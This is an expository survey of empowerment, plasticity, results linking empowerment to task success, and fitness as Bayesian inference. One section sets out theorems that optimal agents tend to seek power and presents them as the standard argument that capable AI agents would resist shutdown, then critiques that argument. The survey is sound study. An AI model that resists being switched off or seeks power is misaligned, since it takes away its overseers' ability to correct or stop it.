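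The tension between plasticity and empowerment follows from the law, because two sequences can't share more information than the smaller of them can hold. Over ten steps with two possible actions and four possible observations at each step, the actions hold at most 10 bits and the observations at most 20. The agent's plasticity and empowerment over those steps therefore add up to at most 10 bits, so if either reaches 10 bits, the other must be zero.

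Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The lever does nothing in the room at one end, where the light changes at random. It controls the light completely in the room at the other end, and partially, to varying degrees, in the rooms between. The mouse gets the most new information from the light where the lever does nothing, but where the mouse has complete control, it can't learn anything about the random process that drives the lights elsewhere.

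The result concerns a particular agent in a particular environment, so it limits effective empowerment but not potential empowerment. It applies only when both quantities are measured over the same period, and an agent may alternate between learning and control. An agent whose total is far below the upper limit can also increase both quantities at once, and a living animal with millions of sensory cells may never come near that limit.

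Abel and colleagues note that, under the definition, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its observations follow from its actions and could not have been otherwise. A rat would seem to have none even as it learns its way through an unchanging maze. The expert similarly has no effective empowerment because its actions could not have been otherwise. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring how observations influence the agent's memory or beliefs instead. They also suggest that an agent with limited memory may experience even a deterministic world as random.

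### Sensing as a limit on control

In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) tries to combine these results into a theory of the interfaces between an agent and its world. The paper is a single-author working draft, and Csaky discloses that a language model helped propose the theorems and draft the proofs. But most of the results used here follow in a few lines from standard inequalities.

Csaky calls the interfaces "bridges" and divides each into a part that the agent sets and a part that belongs to the world. For example, the agent controls a camera's direction but not the light in the room. Whether the agent can see or change something usually depends on both parts.

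Poor sensing limits an agent's control over what it observes. If actions affect the agent's reading only through the state of the world, its empowerment over readings can't exceed its empowerment over states. The two are equal only if the sensor can distinguish all the states that the agent uses. On the five-by-five grid, the agent that senses only its column can reach 13 cells from the centre in two steps, so it has 3.70 bits of empowerment over its position but only 2.32 bits over its readings. Csaky also gives an upper bound on the difference, which is the largest uncertainty about the state that could remain after the agent has seen the reading.

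Prediction and control can nevertheless be completely separate, and Csaky constructs a case for each way this can happen. An agent may learn every hidden fact about its world from its first observation but have no action that changes anything. It may have any number of bits of empowerment over a display that it can set as it likes, while learning nothing about the hidden facts. It may also predict perfectly without knowing anything, by overwriting what it has to predict, just as someone who paints a wall white can predict its colour without ever having looked at it.

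Csaky turned these cases into small test problems and solved them exactly by computer. In one, an agent could either inspect four hidden bits or set an unrelated eight-bit display. The agent that maximised empowerment set the display because it had more bits. It then passed a test on the hidden bits 6.2 per cent of the time, the rate for guessing among 16 possibilities. An agent that minimised its loss in predicting a final state did equally badly, because it overwrote the state. An agent using Csaky's own objective, which rewards reducing uncertainty about the hidden bits, passed every time. He designed the problems to produce these failures, so they show that the failures are possible but not how common they are.

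To judge whether an agent can safely maximise one quantity in place of another, Csaky scales both to run from 0 to 1 and looks at the difference between them for every policy the agent might choose. A constant difference is harmless, because both quantities rank the policies in the same order. If the difference varies by at most 0.1, the best policy by one measure scores at most 0.1 below the maximum on the other. Agreement on the chosen policy alone isn't enough, because the two measures might disagree strongly about one the agent didn't choose.

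In some worlds, good prediction does require control. These are worlds where the agent can get an informative reading only under certain conditions, which never arise by themselves. For example, the agent may have to open a sealed letter to find out what it says. Csaky proves that an agent in such a world can't remove its uncertainty unless it has some empowerment over those conditions. The amount may be small, since one action that opens the letter is enough, and control over anything else doesn't help.

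## What has been proved about empowerment and success at tasks

An agent with many options seems well placed for whatever it has to do next. This intuition lies behind the AI hypothesis, that empowerment helps with a range of goals. Salge and colleagues also asked in what situations maximising empowerment would help with a task specified only later. In 2013 they had examples, such as balancing a pole, but no theorem.

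Several theorems now relate empowerment to success at tasks. In some worlds, an agent with high empowerment is guaranteed to do fairly well, on average, at tasks it doesn't know in advance. An agent that reliably attains many incompatible goals must have some empowerment. But an agent's empowerment can be arbitrarily high and still be useless for the goals at hand.

### Empowerment as a radius

From a given state, each way of behaving leads to some probability distribution over where the agent will be at a random later moment. The agent's reachable set is the set of all such distributions that it can bring about. If nothing it does makes a difference, the set contains a single distribution. Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is the radius of this set, with KL divergence in the role of distance:

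$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \min_{q}\ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s)$ is the reachable set from state s, and q is its centre, the distribution that minimises the distance to the farthest point in the set. One can think of q as the safest forecast for someone who doesn't know how the agent will behave. The radius is then the extra surprise, in bits, that this forecaster faces in the worst case. For the light switch that fails one time in ten, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 after "up" and 0.1 after "down". The safest forecast is even odds, and both distributions lie 0.53 bits from it, which is the switch's capacity.

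The theorem also shows which skills an agent learns if it maximises the information between skill and later state. Every skill it uses lies at a corner of the reachable set whose distance from the centre is exactly the radius. The agent ignores corners closer to the centre, although one of them may be the best way to do a particular task. Suppose a drinks machine has three buttons. The first gives tea 90 per cent of the time, and coffee or soup 5 per cent each. The second swaps the chances of tea and coffee. The third gives tea or coffee 40 per cent of the time each and soup 20 per cent. The third button is the best one for getting soup, but its distribution lies only 0.20 bits from the centre, while the other two lie 0.67 bits from it, so an agent that maximises information never presses the third button.

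Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that skills learned in this way are not optimal for every possible reward. But they also proved that if an adversary picks the reward after the agent has finished learning, the learned mixture of skills is the starting point that minimises regret, the shortfall from the best result available. This second result assumes that the agent adapts by shifting its distribution over states directly and is penalised for doing so.

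The centre of a reachable set can differ from the physical centre of a room. In one of Ji and colleagues' simulations, an agent in a five-by-five grid can pick up a key that opens several closed cells. An agent seeking the highest potential empowerment fetches the key before going to the middle of the room. In an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with a gap, the agent has the most empowerment at the gap if the horizon is long. With a short horizon, the middles of the two halves also rank high.

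Gaps rank high because the agent's choice of direction there strongly affects where it soon ends up. Ji and colleagues express this effect as time saved. Suppose an agent can reach any of four outcomes at will and makes repeated attempts from the same starting state. It needs four attempts on average to reach a given outcome if it picks a skill at random each time, but only one if it uses the right skill. The logarithm of this ratio is 2 bits, which equals the agent's empowerment. In any finite world, empowerment equals the largest average of such logarithms that a set of skills can achieve.

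### A guaranteed benefit when rewards are unknown

To connect empowerment with tasks, Ji and colleagues imagine an agent that has already learned its skills when it finds out what the reward is. The agent then picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Each state's reward comes independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance for every state, so no state is more likely than another to be valuable. An agent that ignored the reward would average zero. Let J be the average for the agent that picks its best skill. In a world with finitely many states,

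$$J \ge \frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

where $I(Z;S_+)$ is the agent's effective empowerment, which equals its potential empowerment if it has the best possible set of skills.

The constant c comes from a formula with a natural logarithm, so the information must be in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The denominator is about 2.02, so one nat guarantees an average reward of about 0.50, and one bit (0.69 nats) guarantees about 0.34. Entering the information in bits would overstate the guarantee by 44 per cent.

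Rewards have no natural unit, so Ji and colleagues set one by making the variance of each state's reward equal to the number of states. With this choice, splitting every state into two halves that the agent visits equally often changes nothing.

The proof compares the agent's best skill with one particular skill and with the average of all its skills. The best skill does at least as well as the better of these two. The expected rewards of the two differ by a random amount, which tends to be larger when their distributions over states are further apart. If the skills carry a lot of information about the later state, at least some of them must have distributions far from the average, so the agent gains by being able to choose among them.

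The bound accounts for a larger share of the real benefit in some worlds than in others. With a perfect light switch, the bound is 0.34 and the actual value of J is 0.80. With a hundred outcomes that the agent can bring about at will, the bound is 2.3 and J is about 25. The bound gets tighter as the agent's control over a fixed set of outcomes becomes more reliable, and looser as the number of outcomes grows. Ji and colleagues' own tests on small worlds show the same pattern.

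So Salge and colleagues' hypothesis has been partly proved for finite worlds where rewards favour no state. The proof does not account for the time and effort needed to reach a highly empowered state, or to learn the skills once there. An agent that spends most of its life getting to such a state may do worse than one that stays in a less empowered state and works on the task.

### Where the guarantee fails

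A guaranteed minimum for each of two states isn't enough to tell which state is better. Ji and colleagues compare two states. From the first, the agent can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty. From the second, it can aim at any of three outcomes, and it gets the one it aims at 77 per cent of the time and each of the others about 12 per cent of the time. The first state has more empowerment, at 1 bit compared with 0.57 bits. But the average reward after the agent has picked its best skill is higher in the second, at 0.95 compared with 0.80, because a third outcome is another chance to find something valuable.

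This reversal is partly due to the scale of the rewards. Their variance equals the number of outcomes, so it is larger for the agent with three outcomes. If the variance is 1 in both cases, the average reward is 0.56 with two outcomes and 0.55 with three, and empowerment ranks the states correctly. The conclusion still holds, but the example needs a slightly more accurate agent. If the agent with three outcomes hits its chosen target 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time, it averages 0.59, which is more than 0.56, with only 0.66 bits of empowerment.

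In continuous worlds, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit vanishes. Suppose a robot can move its fingertip to any of 1,024 points inside a circle with a radius of one millimetre. If it always hits the chosen point exactly, it has close to 10 bits of empowerment over a long horizon. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the rewards at any two points differ by at most 0.002 units, so the choice between them is practically worthless. With a million points in the same circle, empowerment would be about 20 bits and the maximum difference would still be 0.002 units.

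A real robot couldn't aim so precisely, and researchers have to assume some noise anyway to keep empowerment finite. But noise makes empowerment correspond to the benefit only if it blurs the differences that don't matter for the task and preserves those that do, and choosing such noise requires knowing the task.

The guarantee also weakens when rewards favour some states over others. It then shrinks in proportion to the square root of the variance in the direction where rewards vary least, and it disappears if they don't vary at all in some direction. Ji and colleagues construct a world where the benefit is exactly zero, however high the empowerment. For example, a lift might serve 1,024 floors that are all worth the same on any given day, although their common value changes from one day to the next. The passenger has about 10 bits of empowerment but no reason to prefer any button. An agent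 that maximised empowerment would still choose the lift over a cold room with a single heating switch, even though the switch would be more useful.

These constructions prove that high empowerment can be useless, but not that it usually is. But they apply to common conditions. Most robots move through continuous space, where neighbouring positions tend to be about equally good, and most tasks depend on only a few features of the world.

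### What success at many goals requires

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, works in the opposite direction, starting from a person who can attain their goals and deriving how much empowerment that person must have. The researchers disclose that Claude, an AI model, did the derivations and drafted the text under one researcher's direction. The main proof is short and rests on standard inequalities.

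In their model, a person holds one of N goals, each with equal probability. A robot that doesn't know the goal helps to determine how the environment responds to the person. No course of events satisfies two of the goals. For each goal, the researchers take the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, a quantity from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham. They then prove a chain of inequalities:

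$$B(s) \le I(G;\xi\mid s) \le I(A \to \xi\mid s) \le \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

Here G is the goal, ξ is the path of states that follows, A is the person's sequence of actions and B(s) is a minimum that depends on how attainable the goals are. $I(G;\xi\mid s)$, which the researchers call "goal revelation", measures how much an observer who sees only the path learns about the goal.

The left inequality holds because when a person usually succeeds, the outcome is evidence of their goal. An observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got will be right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result about errors in guessing, converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information about the goal. With two goals, each attainable 90 per cent of the time, the minimum is 0.53 bits. The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the path only through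 the person's actions. The right inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's actual behaviour.

Reading the chain from right to left gives a limit on what an agent with little empowerment can do. If an agent has 1 bit of empowerment and may have any of eight goals, the inequalities imply that its average probability of success is at most about 63 per cent, however clever it is. Perfect success at eight goals requires at least 3 bits.

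This result depends on the goals being incompatible. Someone whose goals are all met whatever they do has complete success and zero empowerment. For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another minimum for empowerment, which depends on how the person's success rate compares with the rate at which the same events would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. With four goals and a success rate of 90 per cent, the person needs at least 1.37 bits of empowerment if a typical course of events satisfies just one goal. If it satisfies two, 0.53 bits may be enough.

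None of the inequalities holds in reverse. To show that high empowerment doesn't imply attainable goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who has three steps to enter one of four rooms, near a board of seven switches that don't affect the rooms. A robot can either unlock the rooms and freeze the switches, or lock the rooms and let the switches work. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter any of the four at any of the three steps, or stay outside. That makes 13 possible paths and an empowerment of 3.70 bits, and the person always attains their goal. With the switches working, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 9 bits, but they can't attain any of the four goals. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore lock the rooms. Adding switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

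Goal revelation avoids this mistake, because a person who flips irrelevant switches reveals nothing about which room they want. But high revelation doesn't imply success. Suppose an interface has two goals, achieves the intended one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone rewires the interface so that each goal leads to the other's outcome, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. An information measure depends on whether different goals lead to different outcomes, so swapping outcomes between goals doesn't change it.

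This second case assumes that the person keeps acting as if the wiring were correct. Someone who noticed the swap could get what they wanted by aiming for the other goal, since the rewired interface gives them as much control as before. The person therefore fails because they don't know about the swap, whereas nothing they could learn would open the locked rooms.

Both cases are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how the quantities relate in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state, the person chooses among eight actions. Each action can lead to any of the same five outcomes, with probabilities drawn at random. Each outcome is also a possible goal, and the person picks the action most likely to bring about their goal. On average, the states had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, and the minimum calculated from attainability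 was 0.274 bits.

Within an environment, states with more empowerment tended to have more attainable goals. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of states and 0 when they agree on half. It was 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the minimum from attainability, and 0.58 between empowerment and that minimum, which means the last two rankings agreed on about four pairs out of five.

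Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and revelation and the minimum from attainability did so in 41.8 per cent. With 50 states, two unrelated measures would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so these rates are well above chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe them as close to a coin flip. The disagreements were mostly small. On average, the state with the highest revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

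The simulated environments favour agreement, as the researchers point out. Every outcome is someone's goal, so no control is wasted, and no wires are crossed. Even so, agreement fell as the environments grew. The τ between empowerment and revelation was 0.86 with three goals and four actions but 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. Empowerment is thus a fair guide to attainable goals where everything the agent can control might matter to it. Elsewhere, its accuracy depends on how much of that control is irrelevant.

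### Whether an ideal agent maximises empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a stronger claim about AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. If AIXI maximised empowerment by default, the most intelligent agent by that measure would also be the one that most seeks control.

Their argument uses Self-AIXI, a variant that learns from experience where AIXI plans exhaustively. Self-AIXI has a model ζ that predicts its own actions, and as it learns, ζ is supposed to approach the optimal policy π\*. Hayashi and Takahashi use ζ as the model in a variational estimate of empowerment, and arrive at an equation that amounts to

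$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \text{expected sum of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)$$

The sum is over the steps up to the horizon. As the agent learns, the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment is then at its maximum, and that AIXI therefore "emerges as an agent that maximizes empowerment".

The conclusion doesn't follow. A KL divergence is never negative, so the equation makes variational empowerment a lower bound on empowerment. When the divergence is zero, the estimate equals empowerment. But empowerment itself may be large, small or zero, and a better model ζ doesn't raise it.

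Suppose an agent can spend its life in one of two rooms. The first has 16 levers, each with a different visible effect, but no reward. The second has a steady reward and nothing to operate. An agent that has learned this world goes to the second room and stays there, which earns it the most reward possible. It can predict its own actions perfectly, so the divergence is zero and the bound is tight. But its empowerment is zero, the lowest possible value, when it could have had 4 bits in the first room.

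The equation also has problems. Hayashi and Takahashi use the policy, which gives the probability of an action before its outcome is observed, instead of a model that infers the action from its outcome. Over a single step, this gives the action the same probability whether or not the outcome is known, so the information between action and outcome is zero in every environment. Over several steps, the formula measures only the influence of earlier observations on later actions, which is plasticity, not empowerment.

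The divergence also might not vanish. Under the convergence theorem that Hayashi and Takahashi cite, Self-AIXI eventually earns as much reward as the optimal policy, π\*. But if two routes to the reward are equally good, the agent can earn that much and still choose differently from π\* forever.

Hayashi and Takahashi want to explain why capable agents might seek power even when they aren't rewarded for it. They do not prove that AIXI seeks power, and they report no experiments.

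### Optimal policies and open options

Reward alone may be enough to make an agent seek options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They define the "power" of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent can expect to collect from that state onward, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

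An agent is at a fork in a path. The left branch leads to a single final outcome, and the right branch leads to a junction with three. Any four different values can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, and the best outcome is on the right in 18 of them. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, going right is therefore optimal for three-quarters of the possible rewards, simply because more of the outcomes are there.

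*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the general condition as a requirement that the futures open from one state contain a copy of the futures open from another. That is, relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. At the fork, any of the three outcomes on the right can be the copy of the one on the left. When the condition holds, the state with more options has at least as much power for "most" reward functions.

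"Most" has a technical sense here. Any finite set of beliefs about the reward can be varied by swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way. According to the theorem, the versions in which the larger set of options gives more power outnumber those in which the smaller set does. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for actions. If two actions lead into regions the agent won't otherwise reach, and one region contains a copy of the other, then moving into the larger region tends to be optimal, however heavily the agent discounts the future.

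The symmetry is common in worlds where an agent can be shut down or destroyed. Shutdown is typically a single final outcome, like the left branch of the fork, and an agent that avoids it can still reach all the others. The result is therefore a standard argument for expecting capable artificial agents to resist being switched off.

The argument depends on counting all rearrangements of a reward function as equally relevant. People who build an agent don't draw its reward at random. If they want the agent to take the left branch, they can choose one of the 6 arrangements, out of 24, that make that branch optimal, and the theorem doesn't determine how likely they are to do that. Ji and colleagues' guarantee depends on a similar assumption, that rewards favour no state, and it fails when rewards favour some states over others.

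The theorem also concerns exactly optimal policies, which trained systems do not have. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a longer treatment of the subject, Turner identifies optimal policies with "highly intelligent agents" and then extends the theory to learned policies.

The theorem applies only when one state contains a copy of the other. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, the state with three blurred outcomes doesn't contain a copy of the state with two clean ones, because the agent can't bring about any outcome with certainty from the blurred state. The extra outcome makes up for the blur only if the agent reaches the outcome it aims for often enough, and relabelling the states can't show whether it does.

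Even where an optimal agent moves towards more options, it doesn't maximise empowerment. If we count only the four final outcomes, an agent has 2 bits of empowerment at the fork, 1.58 bits at the junction on the right, and none once it has reached an outcome. For 18 of the 24 arrangements, the optimal agent goes right, because that branch leaves more outcomes available than the left one, and then gives up its remaining options to collect the best reward. An agent that maximised empowerment would wait at the fork for as long as it could.

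## What has been proved about fitness, information and loss

Fitness and loss are more closely linked mathematically than empowerment and success at tasks are. Natural selection changes a population's make-up according to the same formula that statisticians use to update beliefs. In one simple model, a lineage's growth rate equals a constant minus its cross-entropy, the usual loss function for language models. Both results depend on assumptions that real populations often break, and neither involves an organism's control over its surroundings.

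### Selection as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. For competing hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \dots$ and evidence E, it is

$$P(H_i\mid E) = P(H_i)\,\frac{P(E\mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

The prior, $P(H_i)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in. The likelihood, $P(E\mid H_i)$, is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. $P(E)$ is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors.

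The replicator equation is a standard model of natural selection in a very large population whose types breed true. If type i has share $x_i$ of the population and fitness $W_i$, and the average fitness is $\bar{W}$, then its share in the next generation is

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{W_i}{\bar{W}}$$

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently pointed out that the two formulas have the same form.

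| Natural selection | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| share of a type before selection | prior |
| fitness of the type | likelihood |
| mean fitness | probability of the evidence |
| share of the type after selection | probability after the evidence |

In the earlier example with three and two expected offspring, the first type went from half of the population to 60 per cent. The same calculation applies to a doctor who thinks two diseases are equally likely, and then sees a symptom that 30 per cent of patients with the first disease have and 20 per cent of patients with the second. The doctor should now give the first disease a probability of 60 per cent. The fitnesses 3 and 2 are not probabilities, but only their ratio affects the result.

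One can also translate fitness into loss by defining a type's loss as minus the logarithm of its fitness. Selection then multiplies each type's share by a factor that shrinks as its loss grows. Shalizi notes that his proofs use Bayes' rule for this kind of update, and that most of them would work with other losses too.

By itself, though, the identity only relabels fitness as likelihood, and a bacterium's type is still not a hypothesis about anything. Selection is inference only if each type implies a forecast and the type's fitness depends on the probability its forecast gave to what happened.

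Even then, selection can act only on types that already exist. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Shalizi therefore compares Bayesian updating to selection without new variation. He proves that, under certain conditions, the probability moves towards the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if no hypothesis is true. One condition is that the average performance of each hypothesis converges over time.

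### Growth rate as a constant minus loss

In 1956 John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out how a gambler with inside information should bet on horses. The gambler reinvests all winnings in the next race, so money multiplies from race to race as a lineage does from generation to generation. Biologists later used the same model for organisms that have to commit before they know the conditions they will face. A desert plant's seed, for example, can germinate this year or wait, and if it germinates in a drought it dies without offspring.

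*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) lists three assumptions behind Kelly's result: individuals inherit no information about past conditions, all receive the same information about present conditions, and only those whose form matches the conditions survive.

Suppose that condition e occurs with probability p(e), that a matched individual then leaves $d_e$ offspring, and that a lineage puts a fraction q(e) of its members into the form that suits e. When e occurs, only that fraction survives, and the lineage multiplies by $d_e\,q(e)$. The growth rate is the average logarithm of this factor:

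$$g = \sum_e p(e)\log_2 d_e + \sum_e p(e)\log_2 q(e)$$

The first sum doesn't depend on how the lineage divides its members. The second is minus the cross-entropy between p and q, so

$$g = \text{constant} - H(p,q) = \text{constant} - H(p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The proportions in which a lineage divides its members work as a forecast, although no seed predicts anything. If the share of members suited to each kind of year matches how often that kind of year occurs, the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero, and no other division makes the lineage grow faster.

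Suppose years are wet with probability 0.7 and dry with probability 0.3. Matched plants leave 4 offspring and mismatched plants leave none, so the constant is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

| How the lineage divides its seeds | Average offspring per seed in one year | Growth rate in bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| all for wet years | 2.80 | minus infinity |
| 70 per cent wet, 30 per cent dry | 2.32 | 1.119 |
| half and half | 2.00 | 1.000 |
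| always correct, thanks to a perfect cue | 4.00 | 2.000 |

Among lineages without a cue, the one with every seed in the wet-year form averages the most offspring per year, but it dies out in the first dry year. The 70/30 lineage loses 0.881 bits a year because the weather is unpredictable, and this loss equals the entropy H(p). The half-and-half lineage loses another 0.119 bits, the KL divergence between 70/30 and 50/50. Biologists call this way of spreading risk across seed forms bet-hedging.

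The best division doesn't depend on the number of offspring. If matched plants left 40 offspring in wet years and still 4 in dry ones, every lineage would leave ten times as many offspring in wet years as before, and 70/30 would still be best.

In this model, selection changes the lineages' shares of the population exactly as Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of hypotheses. If the 70/30 lineage and the half-and-half lineage start with equal numbers, and seven of the next ten years are wet, the 70/30 lineage then makes up 69.5 per cent of the plants. A statistician who at first thought the chance of a wet year was equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.5, and then saw the same ten years, would give 0.7 a probability of 69.5 per cent. After a hundred years in the same proportions, the 70/30 lineage outnumbers the other by more than 3,700 to 1.

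### What a cue is worth

A perfect cue about the weather raises the growth rate in this example by 0.881 bits, the full entropy, and an imperfect cue raises it by less. Suppose every plant in the population receives the same cue, which is right nine times in ten. The probability of a wet year is then 95 per cent after a cue for rain and 21 per cent after a cue for drought, and the best lineage changes its division to match. On average, 0.425 bits of uncertainty remain, so the cue adds 0.456 bits to the growth rate, which is the mutual information between the cue and the weather.

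In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann define the value of a cue as the largest loss of fitness that selection would favour accepting in return for it. If a cue has a value of 0.456 bits, a lineage could give up 27 per cent of its offspring every year to get it and still grow as fast as it would without the cue.

When all the possible environments are equally likely, each bit of information from a cue doubles the number of survivors. With ten environments and no cue, a tenth of the lineage survives each year. A cue that narrows the ten down to five carries 1 bit, and a fifth survives.

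A cue's value no longer equals the mutual information if mismatched organisms can also reproduce. Suppose mismatched plants each leave 1 offspring instead of none. Without a cue, the best division is now 83 per cent wet-year seeds and 17 per cent dry-year seeds, and the lineage grows by 1.441 bits a year. A perfect cue still raises growth to 2 bits a year, so it adds only 0.559 bits, although it carries 0.881 bits of information.

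Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in a fuller paper also called *The fitness value of information*, prove that a cue can never add more than its mutual information with the environment. They treat each real form as a mixture of imaginary specialists that survive in only one kind of year. In the example, each specialist would leave 5 offspring in its own kind of year. The 83/17 lineage multiplies by 3.5 in wet years and by 1.5 in dry ones, as if it had divided itself 70/30 between the specialists, so in effect it still bets in proportion to the odds. But it can't use all the information in a perfect cue, because its real plants leave only 4 offspring and so it can't concentrate on a single specialist.

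Bergstrom and Lachmann give a simpler proof for a perfect cue. They compare a lineage that responds to each cue in the best way with a blind lineage whose members follow each of those responses as often as the corresponding cue appears. If a cue appears one year in four, at least a quarter of the blind lineage makes the best response by chance in the years when it appears. In each of those years, the blind lineage therefore falls behind by at most a factor of four, or 2 bits. Averaged over all the cues, it loses at most the entropy of the cue, which for a perfect cue equals its mutual information with the environment. The proof does not use the number of offspring in each case.

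Value and information are equal if the best lineage can still bet in proportion to the odds, both without the cue and after every possible cue. In the example with 1 offspring for mismatched plants, this holds as long as the cue leaves the probability of a wet year between 20 and 80 per cent. Weak cues are therefore the most likely to be worth all of their information, provided that the lineage already hedges without them. A lineage that doesn't hedge may gain nothing from a weak cue. For example, where nine years in ten are wet, the best lineage makes only wet-year seeds, and it still does so after a cue that shifts the probability to 85 or 95 per cent.

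A cue can also carry a lot of information that has no value. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give the example of the time of sunrise on Mars, which is just as informative as the time of sunrise on Earth but useless to almost all organisms on Earth. So a lower loss goes with higher fitness only when what is predicted affects reproduction.

### Shared errors, private errors and inheritance

The theorem assumes that all members of the population see the same cue. Suppose instead that each seed senses the coming weather for itself, that its reading is right nine times in ten, and that the seeds' errors are independent. The mutual information between a seed's reading and the weather is still 0.456 bits. If every seed acts on its reading, 90 per cent of the seeds match the weather each year, and the lineage grows by 2 + log₂ 0.9 = 1.848 bits a year. The readings have added 0.729 bits, well above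 the 0.456-bit maximum that applies when the cue is shared.

The reason is that a shared error harms almost the whole lineage. When the shared sign indicates rain and a drought follows, fewer than 5 per cent of the seeds match the weather. With private errors, the lineage loses a tenth of its seeds every year. The growth rate is an average of logarithms, so these steady losses lower it less than rare disasters do. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) attributes the gain to the selection of the organisms that happened to get a better signal.

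Rivoire and Leibler prove that the value of private readings lies between two amounts of information. In the lethal model, the lower bound is the information one individual's reading carries about the environment, here 0.456 bits. The upper bound is the information the underlying signal carries before individual errors blur it, here 0.881 bits. With private readings this accurate, each seed does best to act as if its reading were certain, so it needs no Bayesian calculation, whereas seeds that share a sign have to divide themselves in proportion to the revised odds.

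Inheritance, by contrast, can reduce a cue's value. If wet years tend to follow wet years, the form a plant inherits is a clue to this year's weather, because its parent survived only by matching last year's. A cue is then worth only what it adds to that clue. Rivoire and Leibler show that its value becomes the directed information from cues to environment, which leaves out correlations with later cues that the plant couldn't have used in time.

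All of these values assume that getting the cue does not itself reduce an organism's reproductive success. Under that assumption, information can never lower the best reproductive success the organism can achieve, because the organism could always ignore it. But *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* points out that gathering information does reduce reproductive success in reality, and this reduction may exceed the information's value.

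### Selection and gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A program calculates how a slight change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Natural selection can also follow a gradient, toward higher fitness rather than lower loss.

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the change in the average value of any trait z from one generation to the next:

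$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

Here w is relative fitness. The covariance is positive if organisms with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term accounts for differences between parents and their offspring, and is zero if offspring copy their parents exactly. If the variation is small, the covariance is roughly the variance of the trait times the slope of relative fitness. The average then moves toward higher fitness, in a step proportional to the variance. A population with no variation doesn't move, however steep the slope, whereas gradient descent works on a single network.

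Fisher's theorem, which R. A. Fisher published in 1930, follows if the trait is fitness itself. In the simplest case, where types breed true and have fixed fitnesses, mean fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. In the population whose types leave 3 and 2 offspring, the variance is 0.25 and the mean is 2.5, so the mean should rise by 0.1. The next generation is 60 per cent of the first type, which gives a mean fitness of 2.6. Harper stresses that such results are mathematical facts about anything that copies itself at different rates, and contain no biology.

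He also explains why the replicator equation counts as a gradient. In continuous time it is

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(W_i - \bar{W})$$

where W now stands for a rate of growth. With fixed fitnesses, this is the direction in which mean fitness rises fastest, if the distance between two populations is a matter of how easily a statistician could tell them apart from samples. Engineers call such a direction a natural gradient. The parallel extends to speed. In gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls in proportion to the square of the steepness. Under selection, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, which is the square of the steepness when one measures distance in this way.

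Here, though, the quantities that change are the shares of different types, whereas in a neural network they are the parameters of a single system. In 2021 Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved a closer correspondence for neuroevolution, in which a program makes random changes to a network's parameters and keeps or rejects them based on the loss. When the changes are small enough, this is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, which averages out over many runs.

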